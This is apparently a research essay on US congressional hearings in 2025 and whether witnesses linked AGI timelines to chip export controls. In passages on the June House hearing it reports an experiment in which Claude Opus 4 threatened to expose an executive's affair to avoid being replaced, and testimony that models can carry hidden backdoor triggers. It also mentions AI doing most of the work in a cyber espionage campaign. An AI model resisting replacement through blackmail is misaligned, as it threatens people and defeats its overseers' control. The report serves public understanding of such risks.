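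Some of the answers look like stock text. Cantwell asked whether Lutnick would support the Minority Business Development Agency. The reply began with a statement that it was too early to make recommendations before consulting NOAA, the weather and oceans agency. Staff had probably pasted in a paragraph written for another question, which is understandable given that they had two days to answer so many. The written answers are therefore poor evidence of what Lutnick himself thought about AI.

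In her four questions on AI exports and BIS, Cantwell asked for controls aimed at "the most current threats" and did not ask about AGI. The only prediction she asked Lutnick for in those questions was about the fate of a regulation, and he declined to make it.

### Kessler and Warren's letter

Kessler, a trade lawyer who had worked on enforcing trade laws as an assistant secretary of commerce in Trump's first term, appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 27 February. In his written testimony, *Prepared Statement of Jeffrey I. Kessler* (2025), he warned that America's position as the leading economic and technological power was under growing threat. He wrote that China was "catching up" in many fields, listing artificial intelligence first, followed by quantum computing, hypersonics, aerospace and advanced manufacturing.

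Like Fischer's, this statement compares countries and does not give a timeline. It also treats AI as the same kind of field as the others on the list. Someone who expected AGI soon would have reason to single AI out, since AGI could speed up research in all the other fields. Kessler may have expected AGI soon and left that out of a short statement meant to win votes.

He wanted BIS to do "much more" and promised strong enforcement, but he also wanted a "balanced approach" that would not burden American companies with overly complex rules. This position could appeal both to senators who wanted tighter controls and to those who wanted looser ones.

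Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, had sent Kessler a list of questions the day before. Her letter, which the Senate Banking Committee published, is much more specific than his statement. "In light of DeepSeek", she wrote, the government should clamp down on smuggling, restrict chips such as the H20, and tighten controls on chipmaking machines and advanced memory. Her source for these recommendations was a letter that she and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had sent to Lutnick on 3 February. She also said she shared Lutnick's stated desire for clearer and more unequivocal controls.

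Lutnick and Warren both used the phrase "whack-a-mole" but proposed different remedies. Lutnick wanted tariffs to end it. Warren used the phrase for the way BIS kept adding Chinese companies to the Entity List while they set up new ones to keep buying. She asked whether Kessler would consider automatically applying each listing to all of a company's subsidiaries and affiliates. That would address front companies more directly than a tariff, although BIS and exporters would still have to find out who owned each company.

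She hoped Kessler would strengthen the AI Diffusion Rule, and asked him to keep its requirement that American companies hold half of their computing infrastructure in the United States. She also asked him to update the controls on chips and chipmaking tools at least once a year. Yearly updates would let BIS respond to progress in AI without having to predict it, but if progress were very fast, a threshold set in January could be badly out of date by the summer.

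Warren did not ask Kessler when he expected AGI, and she did not mention it in her letter. About the closest she came was a reference to "accelerating technological change that threatens to upend the global order", which concerns technology in general and could as easily describe drones or cyberattacks. She wrote that the controls were meant to deny China the chips it needs to train and run "frontier AI", meaning the most advanced models of the day. Like Kendler's military case for the controls, that aim does not depend on when AGI might arrive.

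Warren was more worried about trade deals. She wrote that in 2018 Trump had restored the Chinese telecoms company ZTE's access to American technology at President Xi Jinping's request, although ZTE had violated US sanctions extensively. In 2019, he had ordered BIS to approve a sale of jet engines to a company owned by the Chinese military. She asked Kessler whether he would ever relax controls on a technology such as semiconductors at Xi's request.

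This was a good question to ask in February 2025. That July, the administration loosened its restrictions on the H20 and on chip-design software, the latter after China made a concession on rare earth magnets. Warren had foreseen this kind of pressure on the controls by looking at Trump's first term, without any view about when AGI would arrive.

### The other nominees, and Kessler in June

Three more Commerce nominees went before the Senate that spring. Landon Heid appeared in April as the nominee to run export administration at BIS, the job Thea Kendler had held. Paul Dabbar, the nominee for deputy secretary, appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee in May. David Peters, the nominee to run export enforcement, followed in June. Determining whether a senator asked any of them about AGI would require the full hearing records.

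Kessler, by then head of BIS, returned to Congress on 12 June for a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee hearing on the bureau's budget and what its title called the "AI arms race". The administration was asking for more money for BIS, as members of both parties had urged for years.

Kessler estimated that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. He warned members not to take too much comfort from the figure, because China was investing heavily and catching up quickly. The estimate is a forecast of factory output, and neither it nor the warning indicates when the arms race would end. An argument about AGI based on the estimate would also need to establish roughly how many chips it takes to build AGI and how soon American companies would have them.

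### How much a nominee's silence reveals

Lutnick and Kessler made no timeline claims in their testimony, but this may be almost no evidence of what they believed. Nominees arguably avoid predictions of every kind, because a wrong forecast can embarrass them later and a bold one can lose them votes.

The objection applies well to the written material. Lutnick would not guess what would happen to a rule he was about to oversee, so he was unlikely to volunteer a date for AGI. Kessler's statement is short and careful.

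This explanation fits Lutnick's spoken testimony less well, because he made several confident predictions. He said that tariffs would not cause inflation and that the economy would be "much, much better". When Hickenlooper asked about criminals who use Tether, a stablecoin (a digital currency tied to the dollar), Lutnick replied that the government's AI tools would "rip illicit activity out of stablecoins within a year or two". Cantor Fitzgerald had done business with Tether, so he knew the subject. His claim concerns one narrow use of AI, not when transformative AI will arrive, but it shows that he was willing to say what AI would do and by when. He might have given a date for AGI if Budd had asked for one, or he might have had no opinion.

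The senators' questions are better evidence, because senators could ask about anything. Twenty-six of them attended Lutnick's hearing, and one brought up AGI. That reflects their priorities more than their beliefs. Each had only a few minutes, and a senator from Alaska has good reason to ask about salmon whatever he thinks about AI. Still, the next Commerce Secretary could expect to serve until January 2029, and a senator who thought AGI was likely before then would have had a strong reason to ask Lutnick, who would oversee chip exports, what he planned to do about it.

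## The Select Committee hearing of June 2025

On 25 June 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party questioned three witnesses about AI and China. One witness, Jack Clark of Anthropic, said he believed powerful AI could be built by late 2026 or early 2027. Howard Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler had given senators no such date when they testified earlier that year. Clark repeated the date several times, mainly when members asked about state AI laws and testing standards. When they asked about chips, he said that AI depends on compute but did not mention the date. He first explicitly connected the date to chips in a written answer in September, after the Trump administration had decided to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China.

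### What the three witnesses expected

Clark told the committee that the United States could win the race to build powerful AI, but that the technology also had to be safe. He warned that people could misuse AI to make biological weapons, and that AI systems could do things their developers never intended. His example was an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional company. The model read emails implying that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In some runs, it threatened to reveal the affair. Clark said that America could manage risks like this at home but not in China. He recommended stronger chip controls, more federal testing of AI models and faster adoption of AI by the government.

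Clark gave no reason for expecting powerful AI by the date he named. His written statement, *Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2025), contains none either, although it has an addendum of several pages on chips, testing, DeepSeek and energy. Members had little basis for judging the forecast except Clark's position at a leading AI company.

Mark Beall, who had helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, spoke for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. He said the United States was in two races with China, one for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage and the other towards artificial superintelligence (ASI). He described the second as "humanity against time" because people might lose control of such a system.

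Beall's (2025) written statement was starker than his oral testimony. He wrote that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived" and that the United States might need a treaty. When he spoke to the committee, he left out both points and suggested a narrow dialogue with China if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent. He also added a remark on timing that was not in the written statement. He said nobody knew when AGI might arrive, but that according to a "San Francisco consensus" very advanced capabilities "may be here sooner than anyone is prepared for". Later he told Representative Seth Moulton that ASI was a theoretical technology that "could come about in the next several years". Both claims are near-term but give no date, and in the first Beall was mostly reporting what other people believed.

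Thomas Mahnken runs the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank. In *Testimony Before Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party*, Mahnken (2025) wrote that it was "difficult, if not impossible, to predict" how AI would develop, when and how people would adopt it, and what would follow. He called this a fundamental point, and under questioning he told Moulton that an international agreement on military AI was a long way off because nobody knew how the technology would unfold. When Representative Zach Nunn asked whether the United States was prepared for an AI-accelerated cyberattack or a larger threat, Mahnken said that the Chinese Communist Party was making "a huge bet" on AI. He worried less that the bet would pay off than that Chinese leaders would wrongly believe it had and start a war they could not win.

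All three witnesses still supported chip controls, including one who thought AI's course was unpredictable and one who expected powerful AI within about eighteen months. Mahnken called the controls "extremely important", and Beall considered keeping advanced chips from Chinese AI companies one of the most critical national security issues of the time. People evidently don't have to expect powerful AI soon to support the controls, though short timelines could still affect how strict the controls should be and what the government should accept in exchange for loosening them.

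### The questions that drew a date from Clark

| Questioner | Subject | What Clark said about timing |
|---|---|---|
| None (opening statement) | The race to build powerful AI | It could be buildable "by late 2026 or early 2027" |
| Darin LaHood | Whether there was a middle ground on a moratorium on state AI laws | Extremely powerful systems in "the coming 18 months or so", and "truly transformative technology" at the end of 2026 |
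| Seth Moulton | Whether states should keep the power to regulate AI | Very powerful systems in "single-digit years" |
| Jill Tokuda | Whether AI companies should help pay for the infrastructure they use | Truly powerful systems in "several years", and a conversation about their effects in "3 or 4 years or so" |
| Ro Khanna | By when the country needed agreed tests for AI models | Powerful AI at "the end of 2026 or early 2027" |

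The moratorium was the most pressing of these subjects. The House had passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, and the Senate was about to vote on it. LaHood, an Illinois Republican, asked all three witnesses about the moratorium. Clark answered that powerful systems were coming so soon that a federal framework was necessary. He feared that without one, an accident or misuse would lead to extreme overregulation.

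Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted states to stay free to experiment. He said Congress was only now beginning to recognize the dangers of social media, twenty years after its invention. Clark said it was hard to convey how short the time to act was, and that if Congress passed no law, the country should keep the option of acting through the states.

The expected date of powerful AI mattered to these answers. If it could be built by early 2027, a ten-year ban would keep states from responding to it for at least eight years. Someone who expected it in 2050 could see the ban as a temporary inconvenience.

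Moulton replied that he hoped this would "inform our colleagues' votes on the bill". No other member came as close to connecting Clark's timeline with a pending decision, and his reply is enough for the grade "mentioned". The decision concerned the moratorium on state AI regulation rather than chips, and within a week the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. According to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025), the Republicans who opposed the moratorium argued that it would let deepfake videos spread, endanger jobs and infringe on states' rights.

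Khanna, a California Democrat, asked whether some high-risk uses of AI should require third-party checks. Clark said it was too early to say, because the government and the companies first had to agree on the tests. Khanna asked how soon that needed to happen, and Clark said ideally within a year, so that the tests would exist before powerful AI did. On that schedule, Congress would have only about six to nine months after the tests were finished to decide whether to make them compulsory before powerful AI arrived.

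His reply to Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, fits the forecast least well, because three or four years from June 2025 is 2028 or 2029. He may have meant that society would feel the effects some time after companies built the systems, which would be consistent with the earlier date, but the sentence is garbled and could be read in other ways.

Clark's wording also became less qualified as the morning went on. In his opening statement, he said the technology "could be buildable". He later told LaHood that companies "are going to" build it, and when he spoke to Khanna he described it as something that "arrives". People drop qualifications when they speak off the cuff, so it is fairer to hold him to the prepared wording. The phrase "single-digit years" is instead too vague, since it would cover anything up to 2034.

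Clark also told Representative Ritchie Torres that the AI industry would need 50 gigawatts of power by 2027. He based a policy argument on that date, telling Representative Nathaniel Moran that the country should work backwards from the target. Before the hearing, he had said in an interview reported in Semafor's *Beating China in AI is half the battle* (2025) that China was building "tons of nuclear plants" and was well placed to supply power for large amounts of compute.

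### What the witnesses said about chips

None of the exchanges about chips included a date for the arrival of AGI, ASI or powerful AI. Members and witnesses talked about compute, smuggling, enforcement and how far China lagged in making chips.

Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, asked the main question. He said DeepSeek had built its model with Nvidia chips, and suggested that the United States should therefore not sell China its best ones. Clark replied that the competition "fundamentally runs on compute", and that uncontrolled sales would give China the tools to build powerful AI and harm American interests. He had given a date for powerful AI in his opening statement but didn't repeat it here. Krishnamoorthi then showed a chart of Nvidia's revenue rising after the controls took effect. Clark agreed that demand for chips was huge, and said that for two and a half years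 every leading AI company had underestimated how much compute it would need. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that controls damage Nvidia, and it doesn't depend on when AGI arrives.

The chairman, John Moolenaar, was most interested in smuggling. He asked Beall about the Chip Security Act, which he supported. The bill would require advanced chips to have a way to verify their location, and companies to alert the government when they detected diversion. Beall said the controls had "very glaring gaps". He cited an estimate by two think tanks that smugglers had taken about 100,000 advanced chips, worth some $2 billion, into China the previous year.

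Moolenaar also raised the objection that controls might keep American AI from spreading around the world. Clark thought the government could restrict exports and still support that spread. He thought it should stop compute from going directly to China, where the United States could not control its use, and make sure that American cloud companies elsewhere had security good enough to keep rivals from using their compute.

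Asked about the last Cold War, Mahnken said that export controls had slowed the spread of nuclear weapons because the materials and know-how were well defined and only a small group of people held them, but that North Korea and Iran had still reached or passed the nuclear threshold decades later. He expected China to get better at making chips too, and concluded that controls would not be enough by themselves. How much this matters depends on when transformative AI arrives. China has plenty of time to catch up if it is decades away, but may catch up too late if it is eighteen months away.

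Torres, a New York Democrat, came closest to linking chipmaking to the development of ASI. He asked how near China was to matching Taiwan's TSMC, the leading maker of advanced chips, and the Netherlands' ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines. Clark said that China was "multiple years" behind. Torres then said that the first country to reach ASI would probably be the superpower of the century.

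These answers provide most of a strong argument for the controls. If powerful AI can be built in about eighteen months, and China needs several years to make chips as good as the best foreign ones, Chinese factories cannot replace the blocked chips in time. That would answer much of the usual objection that the controls push China to build its own chip industry. Clark stated both premises, but neither he nor Torres drew the conclusion.

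Torres then asked whether the 2022 controls had a "fatal flaw". He had heard that China could still buy chips with less computing power but more memory bandwidth than the best GPUs. Clark replied that the Commerce Department needed more technical staff to design the rules and monitor compliance, but did not say whether this was a flaw in the controls.

When Representative Ashley Hinson asked him about espionage and leaks, Beall said that with export controls there is "always going to be a lagging effect". The government had introduced the chip controls in 2022 but had taken a long time to enforce them, and chips had kept flowing to China. He concluded that denying China future capabilities would also take time, so Congress should act urgently.

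How much this lag matters depends on when AGI arrives, and Beall did not give a date. A lag of two or three years is tolerable if AGI is twenty years away. On Clark's timeline, a control introduced in mid-2025 with the same lag might not take full effect until powerful AI could already be built. That is a reason to act soon and to prefer measures that work quickly, such as enforcing existing rules, over ones that take years to set up.

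Beall recommended passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would stop China from using restricted chips through cloud services. He also recommended setting a capability threshold above which companies should not publish AI models openly. Chinese developers can download an open model and run it on the chips they already have, so open publication undercuts the chip controls.

Clark came closer to an argument from timing in the export controls section of his written statement, where he wrote that the controls had already affected China's ability to scale up its production of advanced AI chips "during a critical window in AI development". The phrase suggests a limited period in which a lead matters more than usual. But Clark was describing what the controls had done so far, so the window could be the years since 2022, and he did not say when it would close. In the same section he raised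 a slower risk, that AI infrastructure would move overseas as the manufacture of solar panels and batteries had. He wanted the United States to have an "enduring advantage", which implies a lead that lasts beyond 2027.

Two days after the hearing, Moolenaar sent the Commerce Department a proposed framework for AI policy. *The U.S. Must Win the AI Race* (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2025), the committee's announcement, quotes him as worrying about China's ability to build frontier AI and about "who the Chinese are willing to share" it with. He had announced the policy earlier in June, so it can't have originated with Clark's testimony.

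### How the members responded

Fourteen of the sixteen members present asked questions. None of them repeated Clark's date, disputed it or asked how he had arrived at it. Two addressed its implications. Moulton said he hoped Clark's answer would affect votes, and Khanna asked for a deadline for the tests. After hearing the date in reply, Khanna asked about unemployment among young graduates.

Krishnamoorthi and Torres endorsed the broader claim that countries are racing towards AGI or ASI. Before any witness had spoken, Krishnamoorthi played a clip that he said came from *The Matrix*, in which humans fight a rogue AI army, and defined AGI as AI that "meets or exceeds human capabilities" and can act without human intervention. He said China was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI". Since he already held this view, his remarks are poor evidence that the testimony persuaded him.

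Torres called for the United States to pursue AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project. Given that urgency, he probably expected ASI fairly soon, though he did not say when. Clark thought the comparison only partly right, because private companies had led AI development, but he agreed that the United States should keep the necessary energy and compute at home.

Torres then spent much of his time on energy. He said that China had built more than 400 gigawatts of new capacity in 2024, compared with a little over 50 in the United States, and that the budget bill would all but repeal the tax credits for clean energy. Because he believed in a race to ASI, he defended solar power more forcefully than chip controls.

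Moran, a Texas Republican, said he understood that AI systems would "soon" be able to do their own research and development, and asked how the United States could benefit from this while keeping Chinese systems from doing the same. Clark wanted American intelligence agencies to find out whether Chinese AI could already do such research. He also said that nobody would want an AI that occasionally tries blackmail to design its own successor. Moran asked where the red line was, and Beall put it at an AGI-level system that could build its successors. Neither witness brought up chip controls, though automated research would need a great deal of compute.

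Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said that what he had heard had probably "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues, and asked whether safety would slow the country down. Clark denied that there was any trade-off so far, and compared AI to cars, which sell better because they have airbags and seat belts. Mahnken, asked whether too much emphasis on safety could reduce speed, said "Absolutely." Clark later told Khanna that compulsory testing illustrated the challenge of weighing safety against moving quickly, which sounds very much like the trade-off he had denied. A short timeline would make Johnson's problem harder, since it leaves less time for testing and makes any delay matter more, but he did not mention Clark's forecast.

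Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, was alarmed by the behaviour of existing models. He asked about the blackmail experiment and whether a Chinese model could behave normally for six months and then change. Clark said that developers can put a hidden trigger into a model, and that one of Anthropic's teams would need about a month to check a model for such a trigger. He told Dunn not to worry about the blackmail result, because American companies look for such behaviour and publish what they find, but Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

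Tokuda spent most of her time on cuts to the federal standards and cybersecurity agencies and on what AI companies owe the public. In her last minute she turned to superintelligence, in the passage on existential threats quoted above. She asked whether China or Russia might lose control of an advanced system, and whether that could create an independent AGI or ASI that every country would have to deal with. Her time ran out before anyone could answer, and she asked for written replies.

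The other members mostly turned to different subjects:

- Shontel Brown asked how workers in Ohio would benefit from AI. In closing, she said that the country should invest in its workforce as aggressively as it used export controls to slow China.
- Nunn called AI "the Manhattan Project of our generation", but his examples were present-day ones, including a Chinese military system that he said could produce 10,000 battle plans in under a minute.
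- André Carson asked about propaganda and deepfakes.
- LaHood's questions were all about the moratorium on state laws.
- Moolenaar, besides his questions on chips, asked Clark how to welcome skilled immigrants from authoritarian countries without taking on too much risk.
- Hinson asked about allies, espionage and Anthropic itself.

### Hinson's question about conflicts of interest

Hinson, an Iowa Republican, had begun by praising the administration for repealing the AI Diffusion Rule. She then told Clark that several important people at Anthropic had held influential roles at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and in the Biden administration. She asked how the company managed "potential areas of conflict of interest" while helping to shape national AI policy.

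Clark said Anthropic's simple goal was to win the race and make technology that people could rely on. He added that the company employed people from many backgrounds and wanted to bring the best answers it could to hearings like this one. He did not mention any procedure for handling conflicts, and Hinson did not ask again.

She had asked about political and philanthropic ties, which are probably not the most important reason for caution about Clark's testimony. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it benefits commercially from a policy that denies them chips. It also buys enormous amounts of compute, and Chinese orders may compete with its own. These interests don't make Clark's forecast wrong, and Nvidia has at least as strong an interest in the opposite policy. But a member who wanted to know how far to trust the date would have learned more by asking for the evidence behind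 it than by asking about people's past employers.

### The claim that this hearing was unusually serious

Some AI policy observers thought the hearing was a turning point. Peter Wildeford, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, called it the "most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted him at length in *Congress Asks Better Questions* and partly agreed. Transformer wrote that the members had shown an awareness that "would have been unthinkable just months ago", but acknowledged that this might be wishful thinking and that there had been a similar burst of interest in the spring of 2023.

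A larger share of members brought up AGI in June than at Lutnick's hearing in January, when one senator out of twenty-six did so, in a single question. In June, four of the fourteen members who spoke used the terms AGI or superintelligence: Krishnamoorthi, Dunn, Torres and Tokuda. Moran asked about automated AI research without using either term. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a survey of the public statements of every member of Congress, found few that took AGI seriously and no clear partisan divide among them. The survey used one AI model to find the statements and another to score them, and it describes its results as noisy, so it is only weak evidence.

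Mowshowitz was more critical than Wildeford. He thought most of the discussion was rhetoric about democracy beating authoritarianism, with AGI coming up only in places. He was also frustrated with Clark, who in his view said many helpful things but repeatedly backed away from the most important ones. He thought Clark should not have reassured Dunn and should have given Khanna a plain "yes" on compulsory checks. He also objected that, when Brown asked about jobs, Clark did not mention the prediction by his own chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would automate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. That was another dated forecast that members might have found useful.

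Wildeford was impressed by Krishnamoorthi's film clip, Dunn's discomfort about blackmail and Moran's question about AI that does its own research. These raised serious questions about losing control of AI but had no bearing on how a forecast should affect chip exports. He identified three challenges in the hearing: commercial competition with China, the danger of losing control of superintelligence, and mass unemployment. The first could include chips, but members who discussed them could take that competition seriously without thinking AGI was near.

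The rest of the press emphasized other parts of the hearing. Export Compliance Daily's *Congress Urged to Pass Two Bills to Tighten Chip Export Controls* covered smuggling, the two bills, Clark's call for more technical staff at the Commerce Department and Mahnken's warning that controls would not be enough. It did not mention Clark's date, which was a sensible omission for readers who work in export controls, because nobody had used the date to explain what the controls should be. Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* focused on Johnson's questions and the danger of overregulation.

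At another Select Committee hearing the following April, Representative André Carson said the June hearing had made very clear that the stakes of competing with China in AI "could not be higher" (*Representative André Carson's Opening Statement*).

So Wildeford's description of how seriously members talked about AGI is defensible, but no member made or tested the timing argument for chip controls during the hearing.

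### The written answers of September

Clark submitted written answers to Moulton and Haley Stevens on 10 September, eleven weeks after the hearing (Clark 2025, *Questions for the Record*). Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, is not on the transcript's list of members present. His written answers do not cover Tokuda's question about losing control of advanced AI.

Moulton asked how the United States could establish international norms for military AI. Clark's first recommendation was to strengthen the chip controls, which he said would preserve America's technological advantage and its bargaining position. He gave no date in that answer.

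Stevens asked which loopholes in the export controls were most urgent to close. Clark first objected to the government's recent decision to license the H20, which he said would give Chinese firms fast memory that the rules otherwise restrict. He cited an estimate by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, that the H20 runs models about twice as fast as Huawei's Ascend 910C and 20 per cent faster than the H100, which the government still banned from sale to China. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered $16 billion worth of H20s in the first quarter of 2025. Clark also wrote that the H20 would let Chinese developers train and deploy leading models in weeks instead of years. That is a bold claim, because the chip is better suited to running models than training them.

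He then made the argument that had been missing in June, using a dated forecast to justify a particular chip policy. He wrote that the time for export controls was now, because large-scale sales of the H20 would speed up Chinese AI "during the 2026-2027 window when we expect very powerful AI systems to emerge". If that forecast was right, a sale in late 2025 might matter more than the same sale five years earlier or later, because the chips would be running in Chinese data centres just as the technology arrived.

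In another answer to Stevens, Clark said Anthropic had found that DeepSeek's R1 temporarily cut the American lead from eighteen months to six. The figure would have strengthened the case, but he did not connect it to the date he also gave Stevens.

Clark criticised the H20 decision about two months after it was made, before a committee that had no power to reverse it. He also gave several other reasons for his position, which did not depend on whether powerful AI arrived by 2027. Huawei's chips had reportedly delayed DeepSeek's next model, which he took as a sign that the controls were working. Prosecutors in Singapore were also pursuing a $390 million fraud case involving servers, and he described the alleged fraud as a scheme to supply DeepSeek.

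Stevens had also asked how Congress should balance tighter controls against the risk of hurting American innovation or straining relations with allies. Clark did not answer that part of her question.

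## The Senate Foreign Relations hearing of December 2025

On 2 December 2025, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic told a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee that powerful AI would exist before President Trump left office. He used this forecast to argue against selling advanced chips to China, as his colleague Jack Clark had done in September about a particular chip. Another witness, Chris Miller, doubted that AI was approaching any such threshold, but he also opposed selling China advanced chips on a large scale. The other two witnesses opposed it too, and neither gave a date for powerful AI.

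### Chhabra's date and Miller's doubt

Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, wrote that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", meaning by January 2029, when Trump's term ends. That is about two years later than Clark's forecast, but "will be built" is a firmer commitment than his "could be buildable". Chhabra did not define powerful AI in his statement or give any evidence for the forecast.

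He did use the forecast to explain why policy was urgent. It comes near the start, and a few sentences later he wrote that "the decisions made now" would determine whether democracies or authoritarian states built these systems. *US sees India as key AI partner amid growing China challenge*, from the Indian news agency IANS, reports that he told senators the next two to three years were a "critical window" for developing AI and spreading it around the world. That window would end between December 2027 and December 2028, while the one Clark mentioned in June had no stated end.

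Miller expected AI to transform the economy through its use in many industries "over many years". He and Chhabra disagreed more about how suddenly AI's effects would come than about whether AI mattered. Both could in principle be right if a company built a system by 2029 that met Anthropic's definition of powerful AI, and businesses then took decades to reorganise around it. The date when the system first existed would then matter much less.

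Allen (2025), in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, quoted a forecast by Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, that AI would have all human cognitive abilities "maybe in the next five to 10 years". That would be between 2030 and 2035, after Trump's term. Allen, an adviser at the think tank CSIS, quoted Hassabis to explain why companies were investing so heavily. Five American companies expected to spend more than $450 billion on AI in 2026, compared with about $326 billion in today's money for the whole Apollo programme. Allen did not say whether he agreed with the forecast.

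The fourth witness, James Mulvenon of Pamir Consulting, studies the Chinese military. His statement contains no timeline claim.

### Why they wanted the controls

Chhabra called access to advanced chips, and to the tools for making them, the most important factor within American control that could let China close the gap. He estimated that the best US-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best. He also thought US-designed chips outnumbered Chinese ones by about "two orders of magnitude", or a hundred to one. Together, these estimates imply that new US-designed chips provide about four hundred times as much total computing power as new Chinese ones.

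Miller gave a more cautious figure. He cited the Institute for Progress, a think tank that had reviewed the available estimates of Chinese production. The median estimates put China's capacity to make chips more advanced than the 7-nanometre generation at less than 5 per cent of the West's in 2026 and 2027, a gap of more than twenty to one. This gap is much smaller than Chhabra's, partly because it measures factory capacity rather than the number or quality of finished AI chips.

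Miller reasoned that China has about a fifth of the world economy, so having only 5 per cent of the world's AI compute would be a major obstacle. This argument is slightly imprecise, because a country can use chips it does not make. Chinese companies have bought chips legally, smuggled them and rented computing power abroad. Miller discussed smuggling separately and saw no evidence that it was large enough to affect the strategic balance. He took the use of foreign data centres as a sign that Chinese companies could not get enough chips at home.

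In *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Mulvenon (2025) was much more worried about smuggling. He wrote that the Chinese military was building its command systems around AI and designing American chips into them because those chips performed better and used less power. He argued that press reports of widespread smuggling made it hard to believe that the military lacked steady access to large quantities of the most advanced chips.

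Mulvenon and Miller may both be right, since an army's planning software can probably run on far fewer chips than a company needs to train a leading model. If so, smuggling weakens the military argument for the controls more than the argument that they preserve a national lead in compute. To address the smuggling, Mulvenon called for proper enforcement of the controls. He did not need a forecast, because he was describing systems that he said the military was already deploying.

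Allen thought it possible, "perhaps even likely", that without the controls China would have built the first cluster of a million AI chips. He quoted DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. He also pointed out that in mid-2019 Huawei launched an AI chip made with 7-nanometre technology, before Nvidia had one on sale. Huawei relied on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make it, and the first Trump administration cut off that supply in 2020.

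Chhabra also had reasons for chip controls that did not depend on his forecast. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a cyber espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, which it attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The campaign shows that AI is already dangerous in hostile hands, but it is a weak argument for chip controls, because the attackers used Anthropic's own Claude Code and a ban on exporting chips does not stop anyone from using an American model over the internet. Chhabra therefore asked Congress and the administration to consider restricting Chinese companies' access to leading models as well.

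He praised the administration for refusing to sell China Nvidia's newest generation of chips, Blackwell, and urged it to refuse the H200 too. "If AI progress continues on its current trajectory", he wrote, people would come to see looser controls as a mistake on the scale of admitting China to the World Trade Organization. Miller also warned that large sales of advanced chips would undermine America's "commanding lead in computing power", but he did not make his warning conditional on AI progress continuing.

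### How the senators responded

Pete Ricketts, the Nebraska Republican who chaired the subcommittee, compared the competition to the space race but said, according to IANS, that "the finish line in the AI race is far less clear" than the moon landing. That remark is closer to Miller's view than to Chhabra's, because a race to build powerful AI first would have a fairly clear finish. Ricketts may have meant only that nobody knew what winning would involve.

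Chris Coons of Delaware, the senior Democrat, compared AI to the printing press, the steam engine and electricity, all of which took decades to spread. His opening remarks, published by his office as *Senator Coons pushes for more investments in U.S. AI leadership*, do not mention AGI. The only date they give for the future of AI is 2030, which is Xi Jinping's goal for China to lead the world in AI, not a forecast. Coons called chips America's "sole competitive critical advantage". He compared the administration's estimate of Chinese output, 200,000 advanced AI chips a year, with more than 10 million from American and allied companies.

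The trade publication MeriTalk reported spoken answers by Miller and Allen about chips and chipmaking tools. Neither its report nor the one by IANS mentions a senator asking Chhabra to justify his date, or asking Miller why he doubted that a threshold was coming. A senator may have asked, since short news reports leave out most of a hearing.

Coons also announced the SAFE Chips Act in his opening remarks, and he and Ricketts introduced it two days later. For at least 30 months, the bill would require the Commerce Department to refuse licences for chips more powerful than those it already allowed China to buy. *Ricketts, Coons Introduce SAFE Chips Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2025) quotes five of the bill's six sponsors. In those quotes, they spoke of national security, democratic values and America's lead in compute, and none said when AGI might arrive.

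Thirty months from December 2025 is June 2028, which falls inside Chhabra's critical window. That looks like a coincidence, since Coons announced the bill before the witnesses spoke and the sponsors did not explain the thirty-month length in the announcement. When the administration approved H200 sales a few days later, Coons joined colleagues in a protest that again cited weapons, cyberattacks and Chinese industry, according to *Reed and Congressional Colleagues Warn Trump's U-Turn on AI Chip Sales*, from Senator Jack Reed's office.

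### The November hearing on chipmaking tools

On 20 November, twelve days before the Senate hearing, a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee discussed the machines that make chips. AGI does not seem to have come up in that discussion.

In *Export Control Loopholes* (2025), Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, did not mention when transformative AI would arrive. He argued that the United States had restricted AI chips but left large gaps in its controls on "the machines that make the machines". The Dutch company ASML makes almost all of the immersion lithography machines that print circuits just short of the most advanced kind. Every AI chip that Huawei made depended on these machines, and ASML could still sell some of them to Chinese companies for making ordinary chips. Ball said that Chinese companies then stockpiled the machines or used them on more advanced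 production lines.

Ball was also concerned about American toolmakers. Japan's Tokyo Electron could sell China equipment that did the same job as tools American companies could not export, so US firms lost the sales and China got the technology anyway. He wanted more diplomacy and, if that failed soon, American rules covering foreign-made tools that contain US technology.

He came closest to giving a timeline when he said that China aimed to catch up in advanced chips "within the next several years". This is a Chinese goal for chips, not a forecast of when AI will reach any level. He feared that China would then match Western AI and sell subsidised chips abroad until American chip companies went out of business, a harm that would build up over years.

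In *Protecting the Foundation* (2025), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations gave reasons to think that chipmaking tools are especially hard for China to replace. He wrote that a factory using only Chinese equipment could probably make nothing better than 90-nanometre chips, which first went on sale in 2004. He also cited ASML's chief executive, who thought China would need 10 to 15 years to match the company's best machines. The chief executive knows the technology as well as anyone, but also has an interest in telling investors that competitors are far behind.

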